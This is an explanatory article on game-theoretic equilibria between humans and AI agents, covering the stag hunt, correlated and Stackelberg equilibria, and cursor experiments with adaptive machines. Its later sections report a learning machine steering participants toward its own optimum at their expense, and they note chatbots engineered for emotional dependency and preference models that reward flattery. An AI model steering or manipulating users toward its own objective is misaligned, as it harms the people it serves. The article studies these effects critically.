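# Equilibrium Concepts for Coordination Between Human and AI Agents

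## What is an equilibrium between a human and an AI agent?

Game theory is the mathematical study of games, which are situations where the results of each participant's choice depend on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a state of a game in which no participant has a reason to change their choice if the others keep theirs. Mathematicians and economists developed the idea with people and firms in mind, but it applies to any pair of decision makers, including a person and an AI agent, a software system that selects its own actions in pursuit of an objective. For example, what a driver should do depends on what the automated car in the next lane does, and what the car should do depends on the driver. The same is true of a programmer and a coding agent that edit the same files.

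This mutual dependence separates game theory from decision theory, which deals with someone who chooses independently of other agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the weather as given, but someone deciding whether to let an automated car merge cannot treat the car that way, because its software is also predicting what they will do.

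### Players, strategies and best responses

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in 1944, derived these numbers from preferences over lotteries, so that players can weight payoffs by their probabilities and add them up. For example, someone who values three outcomes at 4, 3 and 0 is indifferent between getting the outcome worth 3 for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of the outcome worth 4 and a one-in-four chance of the outcome worth 0.

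A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Write *u*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, *a*) for the human's expected payoff when the human plays *h* and the AI agent plays *a*, and *u*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*, *a*) for the agent's. The pair (*h*\*, *a*\*) is a Nash equilibrium when

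- *u*<sub>H</sub>(*h*\*, *a*\*) ≥ *u*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, *a*\*) for every strategy *h* open to the human, and
- *u*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*\*, *a*\*) ≥ *u*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*\*, *a*) for every strategy *a* open to the agent.

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe the same condition as an "announcement test", in which neither player would want to reconsider if both announced their strategies simultaneously.

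A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, but Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The proof matches each combination of strategies with the set of combinations that are best responses to it. That set is convex, since any blend of best responses is also a best response, and the matching meets the continuity condition of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem then guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and Nash noted that different equilibria can give the players different payoffs.

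### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters have lost sight of each other, and each must choose between chasing a stag, which takes two to catch, and settling for a hare, which takes one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with this story, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a boat who get nowhere unless both row. A programmer and a coding agent face the same kind of choice when each can either move their half of a program to a better design, which works only if both do it, or keep patching the old one.

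In the table below, as in the one that follows it, the human's payoff comes first.

| | AI agent: stag | AI agent: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Human: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the agent hunts stag, the human gets 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so stag is the best response. If the agent hunts hare, the human gets 0 from stag and 3 from hare, so hare is the best response. The same holds for the agent, whose payoffs are symmetric. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. When they hunt different animals, either player would gain by switching alone.

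The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let *p* be the probability that the agent hunts stag. The human's expected payoff is 4*p* from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and these are equal when *p* = 3/4. The same calculation applies to the agent, so if each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, neither can do better by changing strategy. Each player's expected payoff is then 3, which hunting hare would have guaranteed, and one player hunts stag alone in three rounds out of eight.

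This third equilibrium is not a very plausible description of how anyone plays. It is mainly useful as a threshold. A human who thinks the agent is 80% likely to cooperate should hunt stag, and one who thinks it is 70% likely should hunt hare, although both would prefer the stag outcome.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare equilibria in such a game. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player at least as high a payoff and some player a higher one. Stag payoff-dominates hare, at 4 against 3. Risk dominance concerns what happens when players are unsure of each other. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff when the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Stag then yields an expected 2 and hare yields 3, so hare risk-dominates. The general version multiplies the two players'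 losses from deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each player would lose 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, for a product of 9, and 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium, for a product of 1. Harsanyi and Selten favored payoff dominance in 1988, but by 1995 Harsanyi had moved to risk dominance.

The threshold depends on the payoff from a failed attempt to cooperate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a milder stag hunt in which the lone stag hunter still gets 1. This lowers the threshold to 2/3, though hare remains risk-dominant. If the lone stag hunter got more than 2, stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. A designer can therefore encourage cooperation by making abandoned joint work easier to undo, without making success more valuable.

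### The preferred-option game and the shared coin

The players in the stag hunt agree on which equilibrium is best, but they disagree in another classic game, the "battle of the sexes", which is called the preferred-option game here. Both players want to choose the same option, but the human would rather they both choose A, while the AI agent's objective scores higher if they both choose B.

| | AI agent: A | AI agent: B |
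|---|---|---|
| **Human: A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Human: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Matching on A and matching on B are both pure equilibria. To find the mixed one, suppose the human plays A with probability *p*. The agent then expects *p* from A and 2(1 − *p*) from B, which are equal at *p* = 2/3. If the agent plays A with probability *q*, the human expects 2*q* from A and 1 − *q* from B, which are equal at *q* = 1/3. Each player therefore plays its own favorite with probability 2/3. They mismatch with probability (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, and each expects only 2/3, less than the 1 that the less favored player gets when they match.

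The human's probability of 2/3 depends on the agent's payoffs, and the agent's 1/3 depends on the human's. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, interprets a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what someone will do, which makes this dependence seem more natural than if the players were rolling dice. Under this interpretation, the human need not randomize. The 2/3 describes the agent's belief about what the human will do, and an agent with that belief has no reason to favor either of its options.

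Now suppose both players see the same fair coin flip and understand that heads means A and tails means B. If the coin shows heads, the human expects the agent to play A, so the human gets 2 from playing A and 0 from playing B. The agent likewise gets 1 from A and 0 from B. Tails works the same way with the roles reversed. Neither player gains by ignoring the coin, they always match, and each has an expected payoff of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

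This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if following the instruction is always a best response, given what the instruction reveals about the other player's action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the two actions are drawn independently. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the traffic light as the everyday example in *Correlated Equilibrium*.

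A signal can give players a higher combined payoff than they would get by alternating between Nash equilibria. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers meet and each can yield or go. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both go, each gets 0. The best Nash equilibrium has a combined payoff of about 9.33. Suppose a device tells both drivers to yield half of the time, and otherwise tells only one to yield, with each driver equally likely to be the one who goes. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, so going gives 7 and yielding would give only 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, so yielding and going both give an expected 14/3, and the driver gains nothing by disobeying. The combined payoff rises to an average of 10.5. This works only if each driver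 sees only its own instruction. Both must also trust the device, which is simple to arrange between two programs that read the same random number but takes more effort when one player is a person.

### How far the players' interests agree

In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same payoff from every outcome. People often describe a human and a helpful assistant this way. The stag hunt is close to a common-payoff game but isn't one, because a player who catches a hare gets 3 while the abandoned partner gets 0. Players who share a payoff can still fail to coordinate. If matching on A and matching on B each gave both players 1, a single planner could pick either one, but two separate players would have to guess which one the other would choose. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating such a game as one planner's problem preserves the best attainable value but loses the information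 about which action each player will select.

In opposed games, at the other extreme, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. No pure equilibrium exists, because the losing player would always switch. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Nash observed that in two-player opposed games, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so it matters little which one they reach.

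Most interactions between people and AI agents are probably mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree. The preferred-option game is one example, and the prisoner's dilemma is a harsher one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would be better off if they both cooperated. Coordination games, such as the stag hunt and the preferred-option game, have several equilibria in which the players gain by matching their choices, and the difficulty is reaching a good one together.

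### What changes when one player is an AI agent

Nash's definition of equilibrium does not require players to have minds, so it applies unchanged to software. The payoffs and strategies have different sources, however. A person already has preferences, whereas an AI agent's designer chooses its objective and, separately, the learning rule by which training shapes its behavior. The trained agent may not behave as the objective implies, so a payoff table may misdescribe the agent even when its designer filled in the table.

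Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, differ widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies, with no human players. Scores on coordination games fell in a fairly narrow range, from 0.62 to 0.85, but cooperation rates under identical rules and payoffs ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The developer's identity predicted cooperation better than model size or generation did. Cooperation also changed between versions, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size explains part of that drop. A person who has learned to expect cooperation from one version may therefore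 find that an updated version plays differently in what looks like the same game.

Behavior alone does not show what such a model's payoffs are. Several Anthropic models still cooperated more than half the time in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when the other side could no longer retaliate. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may not reason backward from the final round.

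Whether play approaches an equilibrium also depends on how the players learn. Garrido-Merchán describes learning rules under which a player's average regret at not having stuck to some single action shrinks to zero. If every player uses such a rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of "coarse" correlated equilibria, a looser class in which a player can refuse the signal only before seeing it. No such guarantee exists for Nash equilibrium outside special classes of games. Even the weaker guarantee requires both the human and the AI agent to use a suitable learning rule, and a designer controls only the agent's.

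An AI agent can also commit. Its policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation, can stay fixed through millions of encounters, and people can come to know it. If the agent in the preferred-option game always plays B and the human knows this, the human's best response is B, and the agent gets 2. People find this kind of commitment hard because they can always give in later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with Shakespeare's Henry V, who kills his French prisoners at Agincourt in full view of the enemy so that his own soldiers know what awaits them if they lose. The act works strategically because both armies see it. Similarly, a human can't respond to an unannounced policy, at least until experience reveals it. The theory of leader and follower play starts from this need for the follower to know the leader's commitment.

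The agent's payoff of 2 from option B might represent another user's convenience, a safety rule, the developer's revenue or a mistake in the objective. The equilibria are the same in all four cases, so we can't tell from them whose interests the agent serves. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, warns that developers can engineer chatbots to foster emotional dependency, and that an exchange that appears to benefit both sides can become one where the company gains at the user's expense.

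Hila also raises a more basic objection. Classical game theory assumes that all players share the same psychology of beliefs and desires, and that each decides what to do by simulating the other's reasoning. This assumption fails when one player is a person and the other is a machine that works quite differently. The objection seems right about players who reach equilibrium by reasoning about each other's reasoning, but it is weaker against the concept of equilibrium itself. To best-respond to an AI agent, a human needs to predict its behavior accurately, and can learn to do so from experience without a theory of the agent's mind. Biologists similarly apply Nash equilibrium to animal populations without assuming that the animals are rational.

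Differences in how the two players value outcomes are harder to set aside. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) pair AI agents that maximize expected payoff with simulated humans who weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities. They draw on a theoretical result that if people measure gains and losses from the outcome they expect, the pure equilibria stay the same and the mixed ones move. Under that assumption, the stag hunt would keep its two pure equilibria, but its mixed equilibrium would shift from 3/4.

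### Prediction, design target and ethical standard

Writers on AI use the word "equilibrium" for three different purposes, and evidence that supports one of them may say little about the others.

As a prediction, an equilibrium is a claim about where play will settle, either because the players reason their way there or because they adjust to each other until neither wants to change strategy. Holt and Roth report that behavior converges quickly on the equilibrium in some laboratory games, but in others the equilibrium predicts behavior poorly however long people play. A well-known failure is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium prediction is no cooperation, but the meta-analyses that Affonso cites put human cooperation at around 37%. Hila goes further and denies that Nash equilibria have any practical bearing on real situations, which is hard to reconcile with the games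 where behavior does converge. In a coordination game, the prediction is also incomplete, because the theory identifies several possible equilibria without determining which one the players will reach.

As a design target, an equilibrium is something an engineer tries to bring about. Holt and Roth give the example of the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. Its designers wrote the rules so that applicants do best by reporting their true preferences. But reaching just any equilibrium is not enough. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the preferred-option game, a learning algorithm can converge to a Nash equilibrium that earns it 2 or to one that earns it 0.67.

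Some methods train language models toward an equilibrium. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that set two policies against each other, while a model of human judgments predicts which answer people would prefer. In the simplest version, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival policy under consideration. Cai and colleagues interpret this as "the aligned policy". However, people are not players in this game and influence it only through the preference model. If that model rewards flattery, the equilibrium will also favor flattering answers.

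An outcome can be an equilibrium without being ethically acceptable, because the definition requires only that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Two hunters stuck hunting hare are in equilibrium, and so are a human and an agent when the human always plays B because the agent will not switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on ethics distinguishes using game theory to explain moral norms from using it to justify them. It gives a good reason for the distinction: almost any norm, including a bad one, can become stable if enough people are willing to punish deviation.

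Even the coin toss, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1.5, is fair only if the AI agent's payoffs can be compared with the human's. Multiplying all of the agent's payoffs by ten leaves every equilibrium in place but changes any comparison between the two players. Comparing payoffs between two people raises the same difficulty, but both sets of numbers then describe someone's interests. The coin toss may be a sensible compromise if the agent acts for another person. But if the agent prefers B only because of an accident in how someone wrote its objective, the coin toss lowers the human's expected payoff from 2 to 1.5 and benefits nobody.

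## Who leads and who follows when both keep adjusting?

In many interactions, one player settles on a course and the other adjusts to it. For example, a powered exoskeleton follows when a person leans into a turn, and drivers react when a navigation app recommends a route. The outcome can depend on which player takes the other's behavior as given, even if nobody's preferences change. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced this idea in 1934 for markets where one firm commits to its output before its rival does.

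### What commitment is worth

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and best-responds. Write BR(*x*) for the follower's best response to the leader's strategy *x*. The leader picks the strategy with the highest payoff once the follower has responded:

*x*\* = arg max<sub>*x*</sub> *u*<sub>L</sub>(*x*, BR(*x*)).

The pair (*x*\*, BR(*x*\*)) is a Stackelberg equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, each player instead maximizes against a fixed strategy of the other.

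Garrido-Merchán gives a small game in which this difference matters a lot. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader: bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, top gives the leader one point more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects top and plays left, so the only Nash equilibrium gives the leader 2 points and the follower 1. The leader would much prefer the follower to play right, but right is a best response only if the leader is at least as likely to play bottom as top.

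If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the payoffs are (3, 1), so the leader gains a point and the follower loses nothing. The leader can get still more by committing to play each row half the time. Both columns then give the follower an expected 0.5, and if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor by playing right, the leader expects 3.5. The leader can get almost as much without relying on the tie-break by playing top 49% of the time, which makes right strictly better for the follower and gives the leader an expected 3.49.

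Committing to bottom already captures two-thirds of this gain, so Garrido-Merchán is wrong to conclude that a leader restricted to deterministic strategies captures none of it. Randomizing adds only the last half point, which comes entirely out of the follower's payoff.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. A follower has no such guarantee, but can still do better than in simultaneous play. In the preferred-option game, if an AI agent commits to B, the human gets more than in the mixed equilibrium but half of what they would get if both chose A. Whether the agent's commitment hurts the human therefore depends on which outcome the two would otherwise have reached.

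### Reacting to each other's reactions

Often neither agent moves first. A driver and an automated car, for example, adjust to each other many times a second, and each may expect the other to react in a certain way. The actions in such games are usually continuous, such as a steering angle, and researchers tend to give each player a cost to minimize. Let *h* be the human's action, *a* the AI agent's action, and *c*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, *a*) and *c*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*, *a*) their costs.

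With the human as leader, the Stackelberg equilibrium becomes

*h*\* = arg min<sub>*h*</sub> *c*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, BR<sub>AI</sub>(*h*)), with *a*\* = BR<sub>AI</sub>(*h*\*).

Here only the human allows for a reaction. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, both players do. The human conjectures that the agent follows some policy *a* = π<sub>AI</sub>(*h*), and the agent conjectures that the human follows *h* = π<sub>H</sub>(*a*). Each minimizes its own cost under its conjecture:

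*h*\* = arg min<sub>*h*</sub> *c*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, π<sub>AI</sub>(*h*)) and *a*\* = arg min<sub>*a*</sub> *c*<sub>AI</sub>(π<sub>H</sub>(*a*), *a*).

Each player's conjecture must also match the other's actual policy, both at the equilibrium and for small departures from it. Two drivers at a merge are in this situation if each correctly predicts how much the other will brake when they edge forward. The concept dates from 1924, before the Nash equilibrium. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) liken it to a Stackelberg game in which both players lead, and note that such an equilibrium may not exist even when the costs are simple quadratic functions.

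In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a policy instead of an action. An employer who offers a commission does this, because the pay then depends on what the salesperson sells. If the AI agent leads with policy π, the human's best response is *r*(π) = arg min<sub>*h*</sub> *c*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, π(*h*)), and the agent chooses

π\* = arg min<sub>π</sub> *c*<sub>AI</sub>(*r*(π), π(*r*(π))).

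The agent chooses how its action will depend on the human's, which determines what the human gains or loses by changing their action. In some games, this alone lets the agent achieve its best possible outcome.

### Five outcomes of one game

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people reach these equilibria when they play against a learning algorithm, which they call the machine. They recruited 20 participants online for each of three experiments. Each participant moved a cursor, whose horizontal position set *h* between −1 and +1, to try to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height represented the human's cost. It also depended on the machine's action, which participants could not see.

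The two costs were

*c*<sub>H</sub> = ½*h*² + (7/30)*a*² − (1/3)*ha* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*a* + 12/125

*c*<sub>AI</sub> = ½*a*² + *h*² − *ha*.

Chasnov and colleagues chose these coefficients to place the possible outcomes at different points, so that they could tell from the participants' actions which outcome the participants were approaching. The costs in the table below follow from the two formulas.

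| Outcome | *h* | *a* | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum (reverse Stackelberg equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The Nash equilibrium is the worst of the five for the human. Moving from it to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium nearly halves the human's cost and leaves the machine's unchanged.

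Even at the Stackelberg point, the human and the machine could both lower their costs by moving together to *h* = 0.15 and *a* = 0.2, where the human's cost would be about 0.068 and the machine's about 0.013. But a machine that best-responds would not stay there, because moving to *a* = 0.15 lowers its own cost further.

### Why a fast machine makes the human the leader

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction lowers the cost. The slope of the machine's cost with respect to its own action is *a* − *h*, so each step changes its action to

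*a*<sub>new</sub> = *a* − α(*a* − *h*) = (1 − α)*a* + α*h*,

where α is the adaptation rate. The machine's best response is to copy *h*, and each step closes a fraction α of the remaining gap. The program took 60 steps per second. At α = 0.003 it closes about a sixth of the gap in a second. At α = 0.3 it closes 97% of the gap in a sixth of a second, and at α = 1 it copies the human immediately.

A participant has to find a good position by moving the cursor a little and watching the bar. The effect of a small move is

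d*c*<sub>H</sub>/d*h* = ∂*c*<sub>H</sub>/∂*h* + (∂*c*<sub>H</sub>/∂*a*)(d*a*/d*h*).

The first term is the direct effect of the person's move, and the second is the effect of the machine's reaction. If the machine barely moves while the person tries out a position, d*a*/d*h* is close to zero and only the first term matters. The person then stops at *h* = *a*/3 − 2/15, which is the best response to a fixed *a*. Combining this with the machine's best response, *a* = *h*, gives *h* = *a* = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium.

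If the machine keeps up with the cursor, d*a*/d*h* is 1, and what the person experiences is the cost with *a* = *h*:

*c*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, *h*) = (2/5)*h*² − (4/25)*h* + 12/125.

This is lowest at *h* = 0.2, the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. At the Nash point, the direct effect of a small move is zero, but the indirect effect is −0.32 per unit. A person who nudges the cursor right from there sees the bar shrink because the machine adjusts in response.

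The human thus becomes the leader without planning to, and need not know that the machine exists. The human's action only has to stay put long enough for the machine's response to show up in the bar. The derivation depends on people learning from how the bar actually changes. If they followed only the direct effect of their own action, as a second gradient-descent program would, play would stop at the same point whatever the machine's speed.

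Participants' behavior largely matched the derivation. Each played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven adaptation rates from 0 to 1. At the slowest rate, their actions were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium and clearly different from the Stackelberg equilibrium, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true.

At a rate of 0 the machine held its action at −0.2, and at a rate of 1 it copied the cursor, so these two extremes mainly test whether people can minimize a bar. The rates in between are more informative about mutual adjustment. At those rates, the median actions shifted from the first equilibrium toward the second.

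A theoretical result suggests that the pattern is more general. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies an organization whose algorithm classifies people who change their behavior to get a better result. Zrnic and colleagues show that the roles depend on who updates faster, whereas earlier research had usually treated the organization as the leader because it publishes a rule and people respond. The slower side leads because the faster side has time to reach its best response between the slower side's updates, so the slower side should choose with that response in mind. For example, if a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. The result requires a large enough difference in speed and suitable learning rules on both sides.

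In one standard case, where a logistic regression classifier scores people who want the highest score they can get, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the people lead. A company with more computing power than its users can choose who leads by choosing how often to update. Reacting as fast as possible gives the users the leader's role, even though it may look like the more powerful option for the company.

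Engineers apply the same principle when they train two models against each other. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), which has no human players, the follower is a language model whose learning rate is 2.5 times the leader's. It also sees the leader's answer before writing its own.

Two people, who presumably adapt at similar speeds, seem to end up near a Nash equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and most pairs reached Nash solutions. Individuals who played both sides, using one hand for each, found the cooperative solution instead.

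### Steering people through a policy

In the other two experiments, Chasnov and colleagues let the machine learn a policy. The machine's action was a linear function of the human's, *a* = *L*<sub>AI</sub>*h*, and it adjusted the slope *L*<sub>AI</sub> over ten rounds. Each round had two 20-second trials with slightly different policies. The slope began at 1, which is the copying policy, so play started at the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

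In the second experiment, the machine tried to learn how the human reacts to it. It added a small constant to its policy in one trial of each pair. It then divided the resulting change in the human's action by the change in its own, which gave an estimate of the human's slope, *L*<sub>H</sub>. The machine's best reply to a human with that slope is

*L*<sub>AI</sub> = (1 − 2*L*<sub>H</sub>)/(1 − *L*<sub>H</sub>).

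In theory, a human who best-responds to the copying policy has a slope of −0.2, and the machine responds with a slope of about 1.17. The human then changes slope, the machine responds with 1.26, and the process settles at the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where the slopes are about 1.35 for the machine and −0.54 for the human.

The participants' final slopes did not differ significantly from this prediction, but their actions fit it less well. Chasnov and colleagues describe the shift from the Stackelberg equilibrium to the conjectural one as significant for policies but not for actions. In their detailed tests, the final actions had moved away from the Stackelberg point but remained significantly short of the predicted one.

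Modeling the human left the machine worse off. Going by the formulas, the full shift would raise the machine's cost from 0.020 to 0.043 and lower the human's from 0.080 to 0.060. Each new machine policy was the best reply to how the human had been reacting, but the human reacted differently once the policy changed. An AI agent that optimizes against an accurate model of a person's current behavior can end up worse off if it ignores how the person will adapt.

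In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different slopes, compared its own cost in the two trials, and moved the slope in the direction of the lower cost. It no longer had to estimate the human's reactions, because participants had already adapted to each slope by the time it measured its cost. This removed the earlier limitation and gave the machine the same advantage that participants had in the first experiment.

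The machine's ideal outcome is for both actions to be 0. Suppose they are, and the human considers moving the cursor left. The move directly lowers the human's cost by 2/15 per unit. But the machine would move left too, by *L*<sub>AI</sub> per unit, and each unit it moves raises the human's cost by 22/75. The two effects cancel when *L*<sub>AI</sub> = (2/15)/(22/75) = 5/11. With that slope, the human's best position is 0, which is also the machine's ideal. The human is not making an error by staying there, because the machine's policy has left no move that would lower the human's cost.

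People's actions moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium to close to the machine's optimum, and the machine's final cost was not significantly different from its minimum. But the final slopes still differed significantly from 5/11.

The claim that play reached the optimum is also somewhat weaker than it looks. Tests comparing final actions with the optimum give *P*-values of 0.07 and 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, with effect sizes of about 0.7. In such a test, the *t*-statistic divided by the effect size equals the square root of the number of observations. Here the ratio is about 3, which implies about 9 observations, although Chasnov and colleagues report 20 participants. With 20 observations, an effect size of 0.7 would have been statistically significant. The move toward the machine's optimum is far too large to be in doubt, but it is safer to say that people came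 close to the optimum than that they reached it.

As in the preferred-option game, whether the agent's leadership harmed the human depends on the baseline. Chasnov and colleagues say that the machine gained at the human's expense, which is true relative to where play started, since the human's predicted cost rises by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096. But that cost is still a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium, where it is 0.144.

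The machine also steered people to its optimum when its slope started at 0 instead of 1, and when the experimenters moved the optimum to other points on a small grid. All three experiments gave similar results with non-quadratic costs.

A human who understood what was happening could in principle retaliate by reacting in ways that teach the machine a different slope. The machine could then anticipate this, and so on without end. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this escalation, and suggest that neither side had the computing resources for it. People also had little opportunity to retaliate, with one cursor, about ten minutes and no view of the other player. The steering worked on people who judged correctly what they could see, but an agent might also exploit a person's false beliefs about the world.

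The biggest limitation is probably that the experimenters prescribed the human's cost function. A participant who has agreed to keep a bar small has no reason to change goals, complain or quit, as a dissatisfied user of a real product might. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people optimize under a machine's policy, but weak evidence about whether people would tolerate it. Chasnov and colleagues think it may be necessary to limit such algorithms when a machine's goals conflict with people's.

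### More dimensions and a different display

A journal version of the study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The closest thing to a replication is *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the same university that includes all three original researchers. The team repeated the first experiment with up to two dimensions for each player, so participants could move the cursor vertically as well as horizontally. Thirty people played each version, and a circle replaced the bar. As before, people's actions moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine adapted faster, and their costs fell.

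The machine's cost, by contrast, was lowest at a moderate adaptation rate, where play passed close to the machine's own optimum on its way from one equilibrium to the other. A machine that chose its rate to minimize its own cost would have stopped there, and play would not have reached the outcome that fast adaptation gave the human.

Isa and colleagues also tested whether people do better with more information. Another 30 participants saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions. This moved their actions toward the Nash equilibrium and increased their costs at the moderate adaptation rate.

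This is probably because the grid calculated those costs with the machine's action held fixed, so it showed the direct effect of a move from the earlier derivation but not the machine's reaction. That is accurate when the machine is slow, but when it is fast, a position that looks better stops being better as soon as the person moves there. A dashboard or forecast that leaves out the AI agent's response could mislead its users in the same way.

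The difference in sampling rates is another possible explanation. The experiment with the circle ran at 60 samples per second, and the one with the grid ran at 24. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, it adapted more slowly in real time when people had the grid, and this alone would push play toward Nash. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the circle and the grid at equal speeds.

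Related work has moved beyond cursors to physical interaction. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot assisted the wrist movements of 20 people while estimating each person's cost function. For a representative participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds, at what the researchers call an apparent Nash equilibrium. The study doesn't test whether the machine's speed or policy determines who leads.

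The method that steered people to the machine's optimum can also work in their favor. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) had 140 people play a game with a machine. Both players had the same cost, but only the human could see it. The machine alternated between holding its action fixed and letting it vary with the human's. While the action varied, people steered it toward the shared minimum, and the machine then used the position they had reached as its new starting point. In the one-dimensional game, this should in theory halve the machine's error in each round after the first. In the experiment, the machine's estimates converged on the minimum within ten rounds in both one- and two-dimensional games.

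The experimenters had again prescribed the cost. They propose exoskeletons as a more realistic test, because people are known to walk in ways that save energy, and researchers can measure energy use from breathing.

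## What does equilibrium mean when the human makes systematic errors?

The participants in the cursor experiments judged correctly what they could see, but people often err repeatedly in the same direction. Nash equilibrium rules this out because it requires each player to best-respond to what the other actually does. Economists and psychologists have relaxed that requirement with models that place the error in the act of choosing, in the human's beliefs about the partner, in how the human values outcomes, or in the human's model of the world.

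Suppose an AI agent playing the stag hunt from the first section hunts stag in 90% of rounds. The human's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the best response. A human who hunts hare anyway gives up an average of 0.6 points per round. All four models can explain this behavior, but they give different predictions about what would change it.

### Choosing better actions more often, but not always

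In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often, but not always. The most common version uses the logit formula:

P(*a*) = exp(β*v*(*a*)) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(β*v*(*b*)).

Here *v*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, given how the other player actually behaves, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β measures how strongly payoffs influence choices. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the player comes closer to always best-responding.

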